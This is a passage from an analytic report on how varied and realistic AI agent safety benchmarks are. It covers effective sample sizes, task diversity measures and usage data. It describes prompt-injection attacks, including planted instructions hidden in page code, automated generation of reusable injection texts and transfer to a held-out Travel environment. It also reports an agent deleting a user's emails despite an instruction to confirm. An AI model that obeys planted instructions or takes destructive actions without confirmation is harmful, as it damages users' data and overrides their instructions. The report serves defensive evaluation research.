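A team can also add variety by changing the sites it already has. In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents generate ten websites, including a shop, a food delivery service, a calendar and a mailbox. They wrote the tasks first and built each site around them. The suite runs each of its 149 tasks under seven conditions, for a total of 1,043 evaluations.

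One condition is the normal site. In the others, the layout is distorted, the page code contains clutter, actions fail at random, pop-ups interrupt the task, or some buttons need a double click, with or without a notice saying so. Eight models passed an average of 54.3% of the checkpoints on the normal sites. The average fell to 43.0% with pop-ups and to 26.2% when some buttons needed a double click without notice. The human testers, who were computer science graduate students, passed every checkpoint in every condition.

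StressWeb is another test of ability, but its results matter for safety. A layout change that stops an agent from doing its job can also lower the success rate of attacks on it. The agents also got stuck in loops. In the double-click conditions, at least 96% of runs contained the same action two or more times in a row, and one run repeated an action 92 times. On a real shopping site, repeated clicks might place the same order more than once.

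Ten invented sites can't represent the web, and Bai and colleagues list the limited range of sites as a weakness. The condition that caused the largest drop is also unusual, since few websites require a double click. The design is still useful for finding causes, because it changes one feature of the interface while keeping the task and the site's contents the same. WebHarbor's much larger collection can't isolate a cause, because its sites differ from one another in many ways at once.

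### The price of a larger sample

Developers who build many environments quickly usually reuse parts across them. WebHarbor's instructions to its coding agents specify the same web framework and the same four demo users for every site, and all four users have the same password. This makes the collection easier to maintain, but the sites resemble one another in ways the real ones don't. A model trained on 123 of the sites may find the 30 held-out ones easier than unfamiliar websites by other developers. A capable model might also realise from the demo accounts that it is in a test and behave more carefully than usual.

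Consistent checking becomes harder as a suite grows. Zhang and colleagues had at least one author review every case, then labelled 4,000 test runs by hand. Bai and colleagues describe their human checking as lightweight. In WebHarbor, the median site had two participants, though some had many more. Eleven people led DTap's 14 domains, and they may have had different ideas of what counts as a severe attack or a fair check. Some of the difference between its medical and finance results, for example, could come from who led each domain.

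Test environments also need upkeep. Tests on live websites soon stop working. When the *WebHarbor* team tried the two earlier benchmarks, bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web's tasks, and changes to the websites had made 22% of WebVoyager's out of date. A private copy keeps working, but it no longer matches the original once the original changes. If Google redesigns Gmail or rewrites its tool descriptions, DTap's version stays the same until somebody updates it, and DTap has 43 other entries to maintain.

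Copied websites are also easier for agents than live ones. Four agents scored 4.4 to 18.8 points higher on WebHarbor's copies of the WebVoyager sites than on the originals, which *WebHarbor* attributes to the copies having no access barriers or changing content. The copies replace some interactive maps and live price displays with static substitutes and can't reproduce personalised pages. The paper warns that a good result on the copies doesn't guarantee safe behaviour on live websites.

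The same questions apply to AI developers' tests of their own products. To compare Anthropic's browser test result with a rival's, for example, a reader would need to know how many environments each company used, what kinds of sites they were, and whether the company had developed its defences on those same environments.

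## How the variety of a suite is measured

The simplest measure of a suite's variety is its number of environments, but this counts a short program with two tools the same as a working copy of Gmail. Researchers can also measure how much of a reference list a suite covers, how evenly its cases are spread over its environments, how similar its tasks are, and how many different sequences of tool calls they require. These measures can give very different results for the same suite.

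### Raw counts

Counts of environments depend on what the researchers treat as one item, as when *WebHarbor* split up websites that share an address.

Test cases are even easier to multiply. *Render Before Reading* tried seven attack wordings on each of 130 AgentDojo pairs, giving 910 trials per model. The paper sensibly calculates its attack success rate over the 130 pairs and counts a pair as a success if any wording works. *GRAD* (2026), which presents a defence, reports 70 attack runs on an undefended agent but warns that they involve only 35 independent user tasks. One attack succeeded, which is 1.4% of runs or 2.9% of user tasks.

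### Coverage of a list

Coverage is the share of items on a reference list that a suite includes, so it depends heavily on the choice of list. InjecAgent's user cases cover about 5% of the tools in its source catalogue, but 100% of the tools it identifies as returning text that an outsider could have written.

Coverage also ignores depth. ST-WebAgentBench's shop administration panel counts as covered, although only eight tasks use it.

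A list can't include failures that nobody knew about when it was written. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes a system that searches the code of AI agents for security holes, and scores it on how many known attack paths it finds. The system also found eight vulnerabilities, in four projects, that matched none of the known paths, so the score doesn't count them.

### The effective number of environments

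A measure of concentration shows whether a few environments supply most of the cases. If $p_i$ is the share of cases in environment $i$, the effective number of environments is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

The sum is the probability that two cases drawn at random (with replacement) come from the same environment. Four equal environments give an effective number of 4. If one of the four held nearly all the cases, the number would be close to 1. For the 629 cases in AgentDojo's 2024 release, it is

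$$\frac{1}{0.382^2+0.229^2+0.223^2+0.167^2}\approx 3.6.$$

For release 1.2.1, the breakdown of 949 cases in *SecOPD* gives about 2.5. The number fell because all the added cases went into Workspace. The table shows the formula's results for several suites.

| Suite | Environments | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 629 cases | 4 | 3.6 |
| AgentDojo, 949 cases | 4 | 2.5 |
| AgentDojo, the 80 pairs in *SecPO*'s adaptive test | 3 | 2.2 |
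| AgentDyn | 3 | 3.0 |
| WASP | 2 | 2.0 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 3 | 2.1 |
| DTap, injection cases by domain | 14 | 12.5 |
| *WebHarbor*, test set | 153 | 153 |

A suite's published total may not match what later users tested, as the row for *SecPO* shows. *SecPO* also leaves the macOS and Windows domains out of its test on DTap.

The formula treats all environments as equally different. AgentDyn's effective number is almost the maximum for three environments, although they share most of their applications. The formula also doesn't measure the value of added cases. The data-theft tasks from the U.S. AI Safety Institute were probably worth adding to AgentDojo, even though they lowered its effective number.

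A suite can also be varied at one level and concentrated at another. *WebHarbor* sorts its full set of 3,518 tasks into five types, and 65% of the tasks only require finding information. The suite has 153 websites, but its effective number of task types is 2.2.

### Pooled and equal weighting

Concentration matters most when attack success varies between environments. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained a language model to write injections and tested it on AgentDojo against GPT-5.6 Terra. Within ten attempts, the attacks succeeded in 17.7% of Workspace cases, 26.4% in Banking, 36.4% in Travel and 91.4% in Slack. The overall rate is a weighted average of these four:

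$$R=\sum_i w_i r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the rate in environment $i$ and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The same four results can produce very different headlines.

| Weights | Overall ASR@10 |
|---|---|
| Shares in the 949-case release | 29.9% |
| Shares in the 629-case release | 36.2% |
| Each environment equal | 43.0% |
| Invented user: 80% Slack, 20% Workspace | 76.7% |

The paper reports 29.9% but describes AgentDojo as having 629 cases. Its results must come from the larger release, because the reported Workspace rate of 17.7% isn't possible with the 240 Workspace cases in the older one. Of those 240 cases, 42 successes would be 17.5% and 43 would be 17.9%. In the larger release, 99 successes in 560 cases give 17.7%.

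Slack has 11% of the 949 cases but a third of the successful attacks. The pooled rate of 29.9% therefore hides most of the Slack problem, while an average that weights the four rates equally makes it more visible. Equal weights are just as arbitrary as the pooled ones for describing someone's work, though, since few people divide their time evenly between email, banking, travel and team chat. Readers need the four separate rates to apply weights that match their own use.

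### Why extra cases stop helping

Two cases in the same environment tend to have similar results because they share tools, data and page layouts. The second therefore adds less information than a case from somewhere new. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview many people in a few towns. For $n$ cases spread evenly over environments with $m$ cases each, the effective sample size is

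$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $\rho$ measures how similar results are within an environment. It is 0 if the environment makes no difference and 1 if every case in an environment has the same result.

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration. AgentDojo's 629 cases average about 157 per environment, so the effective sample is $629/8.8$, or about 71. If the attack success rate were 10%, the margin of error would be about 7 points instead of the 2.3 that 629 independent cases would give.

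Doubling the cases in the same four environments would raise the effective sample only from 71 to 75. No number of added cases could raise it above 80, which is four divided by 0.05. Spreading the original 629 cases over eight environments would raise it to about 129.

The calculation above treats the four environments as equal in size. With their actual sizes, the effective sample for a pooled rate is about 65 in the 629-case release and 47 in the 949-case release. The larger release has the smaller effective sample because Workspace dominates its average. Weighting the four environments equally raises the effective sample to about 71 for both releases.

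Four environments are far too few to estimate $\rho$ well. A standard analysis of variance on the results of Yin and colleagues gives about 0.35. At that value, 629 cases would provide about as much information as 11 independent ones. Excluding the Slack environment lowers the estimate to about 0.05. $\rho$ will also differ between models and attacks.

The formula also assumes that the environments are a random sample from a larger population, but AgentDojo's environments were chosen by hand. It ignores the overlap between cases within an environment, too. AgentDojo builds its 949 pairs from 97 user tasks and 35 injection tasks, so the effective sample may be smaller still.

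### When more tasks don't improve a leaderboard

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar ceiling in real data. They analysed almost 30,000 runs by 54 models (counting the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two) on nine benchmarks of abilities such as web browsing, programming and customer service. They wanted to know whether a leaderboard's order would stay the same with new tasks, new benchmarks or a different scaffold (the software around the model).

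Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1. For a fixed number of scaffolds, it has the form

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{S}{S+\dfrac{a}{n_a}+\dfrac{b}{n_b}+\dfrac{c}{N}},$$

where $S$ is the variation due to lasting differences between models. The other terms are noise. The $a$ term comes from models that do unusually well with a particular scaffold, the $b$ term from models that do unusually well on a particular benchmark, and the $c$ term from individual tasks. The noise shrinks with the number of scaffolds $n_a$, benchmarks $n_b$ and tasks $N$. Adding tasks shrinks only the last term, so even an infinite number would leave the other two unchanged.

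Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind to any one of the nine benchmarks would raise its reliability by no more than 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. But if the goal is to rank models across varied tasks, spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

Breadth could also save money. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144.

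These results support using more environments, with some reservations. The ceiling for a single benchmark comes from the scaffolds, and most of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds. Adding websites while keeping one scaffold would leave that source of error in place. Hardy and colleagues also warn that adding an arbitrary benchmark won't necessarily help more than adding tasks, because some benchmarks barely distinguish between models.

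They checked their method against four outside benchmarks. Their adjusted estimates of model ability matched the outside rankings better than a plain average of scores did (an average rank correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.46). They present this as evidence for task diversity, but both figures use the same nine benchmarks, so the comparison tests the statistical adjustment more than the diversity. Each outside benchmark also shared only 6 to 20 models with the data.

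All of this concerns ability. The same mathematics would apply to harm rates, but the sizes of the terms could be very different. Reliable rankings also don't guarantee reliable scores. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, which matters for anyone who wants to know whether an agent's harm rate is below some limit.

### Similarity between tasks

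Researchers can measure how similar the tasks are to one another instead of counting environments. A common method is to measure how similar each task is to its nearest neighbour, the most similar other task in the suite, and take the median. A suite full of near-copies will have a high median.

*WebHarbor* reports a median of 0.58 for its own tasks and 0.66 to 0.76 for the suites it compares itself with. The comparison controls for size because a task in a larger suite has more potential neighbours, so its nearest one tends to be closer even if the suite is no more repetitive. The half of *WebHarbor*'s tasks least like any other covers about 91% of its websites, so the variety doesn't come from a few unusual sites.

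The measure describes tasks rather than websites. *WebHarbor* shares nearly all its sites with Online-Mind2Web, but the median similarity between its tasks and the nearest ones in that benchmark is only 0.39. A suite could also have different sites but the same tasks, such as booking a room on ten travel sites. A measure that used only the text of the tasks would make such a suite look repetitive, even if the ten booking forms had little in common.

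Wording can also distort the result. Many *WebHarbor* tasks include the login details of a demo user, and that shared text could make unrelated tasks look more alike. In a safety suite, two tasks with nearly the same wording can also differ in important ways, such as asking an agent to forward a document to a colleague and asking it to forward the document to a stranger.

Researchers can also compare cases by their results. If almost every model gets the same result on two cases, the second adds little. Stanford's AIMS Lab publishes a table of results on 1,081 AgentDojo items for 29 models and model-defence combinations, with 74% of the entries filled in. A researcher could use such a table to find redundant cases, although future models may get different results on cases where current models get the same ones.

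### Coverage of tool sequences

In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) measure variety by the sequence of tools that a task requires an agent to use. They argue that people who write a scenario first and work out the tool calls afterwards tend to repeat a few familiar patterns. The 50 airline tasks in τ²-Bench, a test of customer service agents, require only 30 different tool sequences.

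The TASTE method starts from the sequences. A simple statistical model learns from a language model's judgements of which sequences are plausible, then proposes thousands of them. TASTE groups similar sequences and picks one from each group. Language models write a full task around each chosen sequence, and an agent tries the task with partial hints to confirm that it can be solved. The new suite of 278 tasks cost $725 to generate.

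The researchers measure the difference between two sequences of tool calls by the total score of the edits needed to turn one into the other. Replacing a search for direct flights with a search for one-stop flights scores 0.33, because the tools do similar jobs. Replacing a booking with a cancellation scores 0.66, because both change data but do different things. Adding or removing a call scores 1. The researchers also calculate the share of runs of two to six consecutive tools that are distinct. The table compares the airline tasks.

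| Measure | Original tasks | TASTE tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tool calls | 2.84 | 11.36 |
| Different sequences among 50 tasks | 30 | 50 |
| Different pairs of consecutive tools | 20 | 133 |
| Average distance between sequences | 3.76 | 8.42 |
| Share of short runs that are distinct | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Entropy of tool use, in bits | 2.60 | 3.50 |

Entropy also measures concentration. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of tools, which rises from about 6 to about 11.

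The new tasks are four times as long, which makes some of these gains look larger than they are. Longer sequences can differ in more places, so the average distance would rise even if the patterns were no more varied. The distance divided by the average number of calls fell from 1.32 to 0.74. The share of distinct runs is better evidence, because it doubled even though longer sequences have more chances to repeat a run. That measure isn't consistent across domains, though, and in the retail tasks the share of distinct pairs fell from 0.15 to 0.12.

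In another comparison, Keren and colleagues kept the lengths equal and asked GPT-6 Luna to write 100 airline sequences directly. TASTE's 100 had more distinct short runs (0.84 compared with 0.49) but only a slightly greater average distance (3.51 compared with 3.34). GPT-6 Luna's sequences used the tools more evenly and would score higher on entropy, so which set is more varied depends on the measure. Nobody checked whether these sequences were plausible, and random, meaningless sequences can score very well on all three measures.

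Agents also did worse on the new tasks. With one simulated customer, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on airline tasks fell from 72% to 34%. That drop doesn't show that greater variety exposed more weaknesses, because the researchers also made the tasks longer, the customers less cooperative and the database more confusing.

For safety, the biggest gap is that a tool sequence leaves out what each call contains and why the agent made it. In the earlier example of the planted "Cake" entry, the agent lists the files, opens the notes and adds something to the calendar. It would make the same calls if the user had asked for the entry. Sequence coverage is also less informative for agents that use a browser or desktop, because nearly every task there consists of clicking, typing and scrolling.

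### Whether the measures predict safety failures

These measures would be more useful if suites with higher scores also revealed more kinds of failure. *WebHarbor* and TASTE don't test this, because their tasks contain no attacks or other safety hazards. The outside check by Hardy and colleagues comes closest in method, but it tests whether scores predict rankings of ability.

Researchers could run a direct test with a large safety suite such as DTap. They could draw many subsets with the same number of cases, some concentrated in two or three domains and others spread over ten. They would give an attacker the same budget on each subset and record the kinds of failure it found. They would then check which subsets' failures best predicted those in the domains left out. The subsets would need similar task lengths and difficulty, or the test would have the same problem as the comparison of TASTE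 with the original tasks.

The researchers would also need people to read the agents' logs for harm that the suite's checks don't cover. Otherwise, they would miss failures like those *AgentXploit* found outside its list, and they would overrate a suite that covered the list well.

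## How the suites compare with what deployed agents meet

DTap sets 222 of its 1,998 injection cases, or 11%, in one simulated hospital. Whether that share is too large depends on what the suite should reflect. Presumably few people hand patients' records to an agent today, so the share is too large if the suite should reflect current use. It is reasonable if the suite should reflect the work people do, since health care employs a great many people. The hospital is hardly relevant if the suite should reflect the public web, because a hospital's records system is very different from a stranger's web page. But an agent that overlooks an allergy could kill someone, so 11% may be too little if the suite should reflect possible harm.

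Each of these four yardsticks needs its own data, and data on current use are scarce. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, there is limited evidence about which environments agents access. Two studies of very different users give a partial picture.

### RealClawBench's 76,155 sessions

In *RealClawBench*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) used logs from OpenClaw, an agent program that can edit files and run commands. They grouped 450,766 calls into 110,170 sessions and kept the 76,155 in which the agent had at least one tool. All the sessions came from one organisation's employees doing ordinary work.

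The researchers sorted these sessions and the tasks of existing benchmarks into the same categories, such as fixing a bug or extracting data, and compared the two mixes. One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $p_c$ is the share of real sessions in category $c$, $q_c$ is the share of benchmark tasks and $m_c$ is the average of the two, it is

$$\text{JSD}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_c p_c\log_2\frac{p_c}{m_c}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_c q_c\log_2\frac{q_c}{m_c}.$$

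The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no category in common.

They also searched each benchmark's instructions for eight signals that a request depends on a particular working environment, such as naming an existing folder or project, setting a constraint like a file format, or requiring the agent to run a command. A dash in the table means the public material didn't allow a fair calculation.

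| Benchmark | Distance from real sessions | Signals per task (of 8) | Tasks that name an existing folder or project |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealClawBench | 0.146 | 6.37 | 38.4% |
| WildClawBench (made for OpenClaw) | 0.283 | – | – |
| Claw-Eval (made for OpenClaw) | 0.335 | 3.20 | 0.3% |
| WorkArena (business web tasks) | 0.607 | – | – |
| SWE-bench (faults in code projects) | 0.615 | 3.85 | 16.0% |
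| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 0.905 | 4.73 | 3.4% |
| WebArena | 1.000 | 0.38 | 0.0% |
| OSWorld | 1.000 | – | – |

RealClawBench has an advantage because Lv and colleagues built its 281 tasks from these sessions. They therefore repeated the comparison with 11,638 later sessions that had supplied none of the tasks. RealClawBench was still the closest, at 0.120.

As Lv and colleagues point out, a distance of 1.000 doesn't mean that WebArena's and OSWorld's tasks are unrealistic. The categories come from OpenClaw's users, who are mostly developers, so there is no category for buying shoes. The exact 1.000 for OSWorld is still surprising, because the categories include producing an office file and setting up software, and OSWorld has tasks with spreadsheets and the terminal. The sorting may have missed some overlap.

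The comparison includes no safety suites, but four of those described earlier use WebArena's sites and four use OSWorld's desktop. A company whose staff use agents the way this organisation does would learn little from most of their tasks. RiOSWorld's 41 coding tasks and OS-BLIND's programming projects are exceptions.

A safety suite based on real sessions would still need some invented data. Lv and colleagues discarded sessions that contained secrets, and tasks that relied on credentials or private services were more likely to drop out. This protected the employees and made the tasks repeatable, but it also removed many of the situations in which an agent could do the most damage. A safety team that copied this method would get a realistic mix of work with little sensitive data, and would have to add made-up passwords and customer records.

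### What Comet's users ask for

The pattern is quite different for Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the company Perplexity. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) classified every agent request from a random sample of 100,000 Comet agent users between July and October 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Perplexity.

Productivity made up 36% of requests, learning and research 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. Courses were the largest subtopic, at 13%, and help with exercises was the most common single task, at 9%. Perplexity had opened Comet to university students in September, which may have raised the share for courses. Personal use accounted for 55% of requests.

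All four WebArena-based safety suites include GitLab. This fits the OpenClaw sessions, where work on code dominates, but programming isn't among the subtopics that Yang, Yonack and colleagues list as having more than 5% of Comet's requests. WebArena's shop and forum match Comet's requests better, because shopping for goods made up 9% of them and social media 7%. None of the WebArena-based suites, AgentDojo or AgentDyn includes a learning site, though learning was the largest subtopic.

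Neither group of users represents everyone who uses agents now. The Comet data are more than a year old and overrepresent enthusiasts. Users who joined on the first day of release made, on average, nine times as many agent requests as those who joined when Comet opened to everyone.

### What a handful of sites can represent

Yang, Yonack and colleagues also measured how much of each subtopic takes place on its five most used sites. The shares vary greatly:

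| Subtopic | Requests on the top five sites |
|---|---|
| Music | 97% |
| Videos | 97% |
| Professional networking | 96% |
| Project management | 37% |
| Shopping for services | 35% |
| Account management | 28% |

Five well-chosen copies would represent nearly all the sites where agents play music, but for account management they would miss the sites that receive 72% of the requests. Account management makes up 7% of all requests to Comet's agent, so about 5% of all requests were for account management outside the five main sites. In this comparison at least, a handful of sites covers the riskier task less well. A mistake when logging in or changing settings can lock a user out or expose private data, while playing the wrong song does little harm.

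Copying the top five sites for each of the classification's 25 subtopics would take at most 125 copies, and fewer in practice because some sites, such as Facebook, serve several subtopics. If the shares in the table are the extremes, those copies would cover between 28% and 97% of the classified requests. WebHarbor has 153 sites, so a team can build that many copies, but WASP has only two.

A copy of a site may also leave out some of what agents do on the real one. For example, a copy of a video site might let the agent search for and play videos but not change the account's password. The 97% for videos is therefore an upper limit on what five copies could represent.

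Usage shares would be most useful combined with harm rates. Lv and colleagues define an ability score that weights each task category by its share of real sessions, and harm could be scored the same way. For Comet, harm rates are missing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of deployed agents, found no published safety evaluation specific to Comet's agent and no third-party testing.

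### What people do at work

A suite could instead try to match the work that people do, including work they don't yet give to agents. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market. They used the 23 job families ("domains") and 41 general work activities ("skills") in O\*NET, a government catalogue of occupations. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 label each task with the domains and skills it involved.

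The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks. To limit the labeling, Wang and colleagues sampled the larger benchmarks in batches of five and stopped when new batches added little coverage. This left 10,288 tasks, including 300 of WebArena's 812. To check the stopping rule, they replayed it 500 times, with each benchmark's sampled tasks in a different order each time. The stopping point was stable, but reshuffling the sampled tasks can't show what the unsampled tasks would have added.

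The paper describes two checks of GPT-5's labels. The first used two human annotators and 90 tasks, and found 90.9% agreement on domains and 89.3% on skills. In the second, three annotators reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model on 92% of domains and 93% of skills. Roughly one label in ten is open to dispute, which matters most for domains with only a few tasks.

Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 domains (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 skills (85.4%). WebArena alone covers nine domains and 18 skills, and OSWorld covers seven domains and 19 skills. These figures are fairly high for so few applications, partly because a single task is enough to cover a domain, and one online shop can host tasks about sales, accounts and office administration.

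The distribution of tasks looks much worse than the coverage. Most of the effort goes into computer and mathematical work, which makes up 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the labelled examples and legal work for 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. They suggest that benchmark makers favour work with clear instructions and easily checked results.

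Makers of safety suites have the same incentive. A program can detect a deleted file or a payment to a stranger more easily than it can detect that an agent has agreed to a bad contract. But not every safety suite shares the skew towards programming. In DTap, 10% of the injection cases involve legal work, about 30 times the share in the capability benchmarks. SafePro, one of the 40 suites in the survey by Li and colleagues, has 275 tasks from 51 occupations.

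It is also debatable whether benchmarks should match employment. The number of people in a job doesn't measure how much of their work they will give to an agent, and more than half of Comet's requests weren't for work. *How are AI agents used?* reports that agents with tools for taking action are used mainly in computer-based occupations. The benchmarks' emphasis on programming may therefore match current use better than it matches the workforce.

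### How realistic the environments are

A suite can have the right sites and tasks but still simulate them crudely. Li and colleagues sorted their 40 safety benchmarks by the realism of the environment:

| Environment | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A language model makes up the tools' responses | 1 |
| Sandboxed: structured or simulated tools, isolated from real systems | 34 |
| Containerised: real tools in an isolated machine | 4 |
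| Live: real websites or services | 1 |

Two of these classifications look wrong. WASP, the only benchmark classed as live, runs on private copies of its sites. AgentDojo is classed as containerised, although its tools are simulated. Moving WASP to the containerised group and AgentDojo to the sandboxed group would leave 35 benchmarks sandboxed, four containerised and none live.

Li and colleagues argue that more realistic tests consistently find more unsafe behaviour. For example, they compare OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools in containers and reports unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of cases, with ToolEmu, where a language model emulates the tools and the failure rate is 23.9%. This comparison can't isolate the effect of realism. The 23.9% is for the safest agent tested in ToolEmu, while the OpenAgentSafety figures cover only the tasks it classes as vulnerable to safety failures. The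 two suites also use different tasks, models and definitions of unsafe behaviour.

An emulator can exaggerate danger as well as hide it. Human reviewers judged only 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified to be realistic risks. Attacks can also succeed less often in a more realistic suite. Agents in WASP reached the attacker's full goal in at most 17% of cases, while attacks on GPT-4o in the less realistic AgentDojo succeeded in 47.7%. Realistic websites are hard to use, which can stop an agent from completing either its assigned task or the attack.

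A controlled test would run the same agent on the same tasks with the same checks, once with simulated tools and once with real ones. RAS-Eval, another suite in the survey, supports both, so it might be a good place to start.

Li and colleagues found that nobody had checked any of the 40 benchmarks against incidents in deployment. Doing so would require records of the incidents and the total number of runs. Researchers could then calculate an incident rate for each kind of site or task, and see whether the environments with high harm rates in the test also produced more incidents in deployment.

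In February 2026, a user reported that OpenClaw had started deleting emails despite an instruction to confirm before acting. Li and colleagues cite this as a case in which the software lost the safety instruction when it shortened a long session's history. None of the 40 benchmarks tests for that failure. A suite of short tasks can't test for it, however many websites it includes, because the history never gets long enough to need shortening.

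### Planted instructions on real pages

The hostile text that agents encounter also matters for injection tests. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They checked pages at 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. After removing false alarms, such as articles about prompt injection, they found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages.

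| Who added the instruction | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| A contributor, for example in a job advert | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user, for example in a comment | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |
| Total | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |

WASP allows its attacker only issues, posts and comments, which resemble the rarest group in the table, users' text. That group is less rare when counted by hosts (roughly, separate websites) instead of instructions, appearing on 81 of the 285 hosts, or 28%. An operator can put the same line on thousands of pages at once, which inflates the count of instructions.

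The planted instructions also have different aims from those in the safety suites. Khodayari and colleagues added two more sources, for a total of 15,387 examples, some with more than one aim. They classed 8,894 as attempts to disrupt or degrade AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. They also counted 4,093 attempts to stop AI systems from reusing content and 3,096 attempts to detect bots, but only 13 attempts to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions. In InjecAgent, by contrast, 32 of the 62 attacker goals involve stealing private data.

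About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code. An agent that reads the code might see them, but one that works only from screenshots would not, so a page that tests the first agent may not test the second.

Most of the planted text was also weak. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages in four formats, in 5,200 trials. Smaller models given plain text followed the planted instruction in up to 8% of trials. When the format preserved the page's structure, models followed it in 0.2% to 1.1% of trials. The models were only writing summaries, so these figures don't show how often an agent with tools would take a harmful action.

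The search probably undercounts subtle attacks, because it could find only instructions that contained known phrases. Almost all of the results (99%) tried to replace the model's task outright, but this share is high partly because many of the search phrases do that too. The search could easily have missed attacks written to look like part of the user's job, as with the near-miss goals on AgentDyn that worked better against GPT-5.6 Sol.

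Google ran its own search of Common Crawl and cautions that the archive leaves out pages behind a login and most social media. It also can't include private mailboxes, shared drives or team chats, where AgentDojo and DTap place many of their attacks. According to SecurityWeek, Google found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search engine optimisation, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

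Khodayari and colleagues found planted text on about one page in 124,000. At that rate, an agent that opened 100 random pages a day would come across such a page about every three and a half years, and a million such agents would together come across about 800 a day. Real agents don't choose pages at random, and an attacker would prefer pages they are likely to visit, so the true rate could be much higher.

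The suites measure something else. In simplified form, the chance of harm from an injection on a given job is

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{agent reads an attack})\times P(\text{attack succeeds}\mid\text{agent reads it}).$$

Suites such as AgentDojo and WASP make it almost certain that the agent will meet an attack, then estimate how often the attack succeeds. That is sensible for comparing defences, but a 5% attack success rate doesn't mean that 5% of a user's jobs will end in harm.

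### Whether a suite has to resemble use

A suite's makers could reply that it only needs to include the ways in which agents fail, or the cases in which failure would be worst, even if it doesn't resemble ordinary use. The evidence from the web partly supports this. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the planted instructions in their data, so much of the hostile text on the web may work in the same few ways. Attackers also adapt, so although data theft is rare on public pages now, testing for it only once it became common would be too late.

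The argument is weaker if the setting affects whether an attack works, as it seemed to in InjecAgent. In OS-BLIND, Claude 4.5 Opus spotted a suspicious script in an email but ran one inside a tidy project. Results from a suite that tested the right mechanism in only one of those settings would be misleading about the other. Designers can also include only the mechanisms they know about, and all 40 benchmarks had left out the one involved in the incident with the deleted emails.

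Aiming for the worst case is a reason to test more environments. An attacker can choose the site where an agent is weakest, so the highest attack success rate matters more than the average. Suppose an agent is especially easy to attack in 5% of the environments it might enter. A random sample of $n$ environments includes at least one of these with probability $1-0.95^n$, which is 19% for four environments, 51% for 14 and 90% for 44. Designers can improve on random sampling by looking for likely weak spots, such as places where strangers can write a lot of text, but they need some variety to learn where the weak spots are.

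The worst cases also need more weight in the score. Li and colleagues found that only two of the 40 benchmarks weight failures by severity. In the others, an unnecessary notification can count as much as a $10,000 transfer to the wrong account, so including severe cases does little to make the overall rate reflect severe harm.

How closely a suite should match real usage probably depends on the source of the harm. Attackers choose their targets, so injection tests should concentrate on vulnerable and dangerous environments, even if users seldom visit them. Harm from ordinary requests depends on what users ask for. For example, if an agent overwrites the wrong file once in every thousand editing jobs, the damage depends on how many editing jobs people give it and how valuable the files are. Suites such as OSGuard could therefore benefit more from usage data than AgentDojo or WASP.

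## Whether automated attacks carry over to unseen environments

A test suite might need only a few environments if a weakness found in one usually appeared in the others. Researchers can check this by developing an attack in some environments and then trying it in one they left out. Automated attacks suit this check because a program generates the hostile text, so researchers know exactly which environments they used to develop it.

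Some of these programs produce a fixed text that fits around any attacker goal, and the researchers reuse it word for word in the new environment. Others are language models that learn through practice to write a new text for each case. These models should work better in an unfamiliar environment because they can adapt the text to the user's request.

### Travel as the held-out workplace

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr chose five user tasks and four attacker goals from each of AgentDojo's four workplaces. This gives 20 pairs per workplace and 80 in total. They developed reusable texts on 18 pairs, with six each from Workspace, Banking and Slack and none from Travel.

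The more successful method used GPT-5 to propose wording and revise it based on the target agent's responses. Running it four times against each target model produced four reusable texts per model. Trying each text six times on every pair gave 480 Travel runs per model, but those runs involve only 20 pairs and four texts.

On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the texts succeeded in 45.2% of all runs and in about 42% of runs on Travel. The Travel figure follows from the paper's average of about 21% across the two models attacked this way, since the rate on the other model, GPT-5, was 0%.

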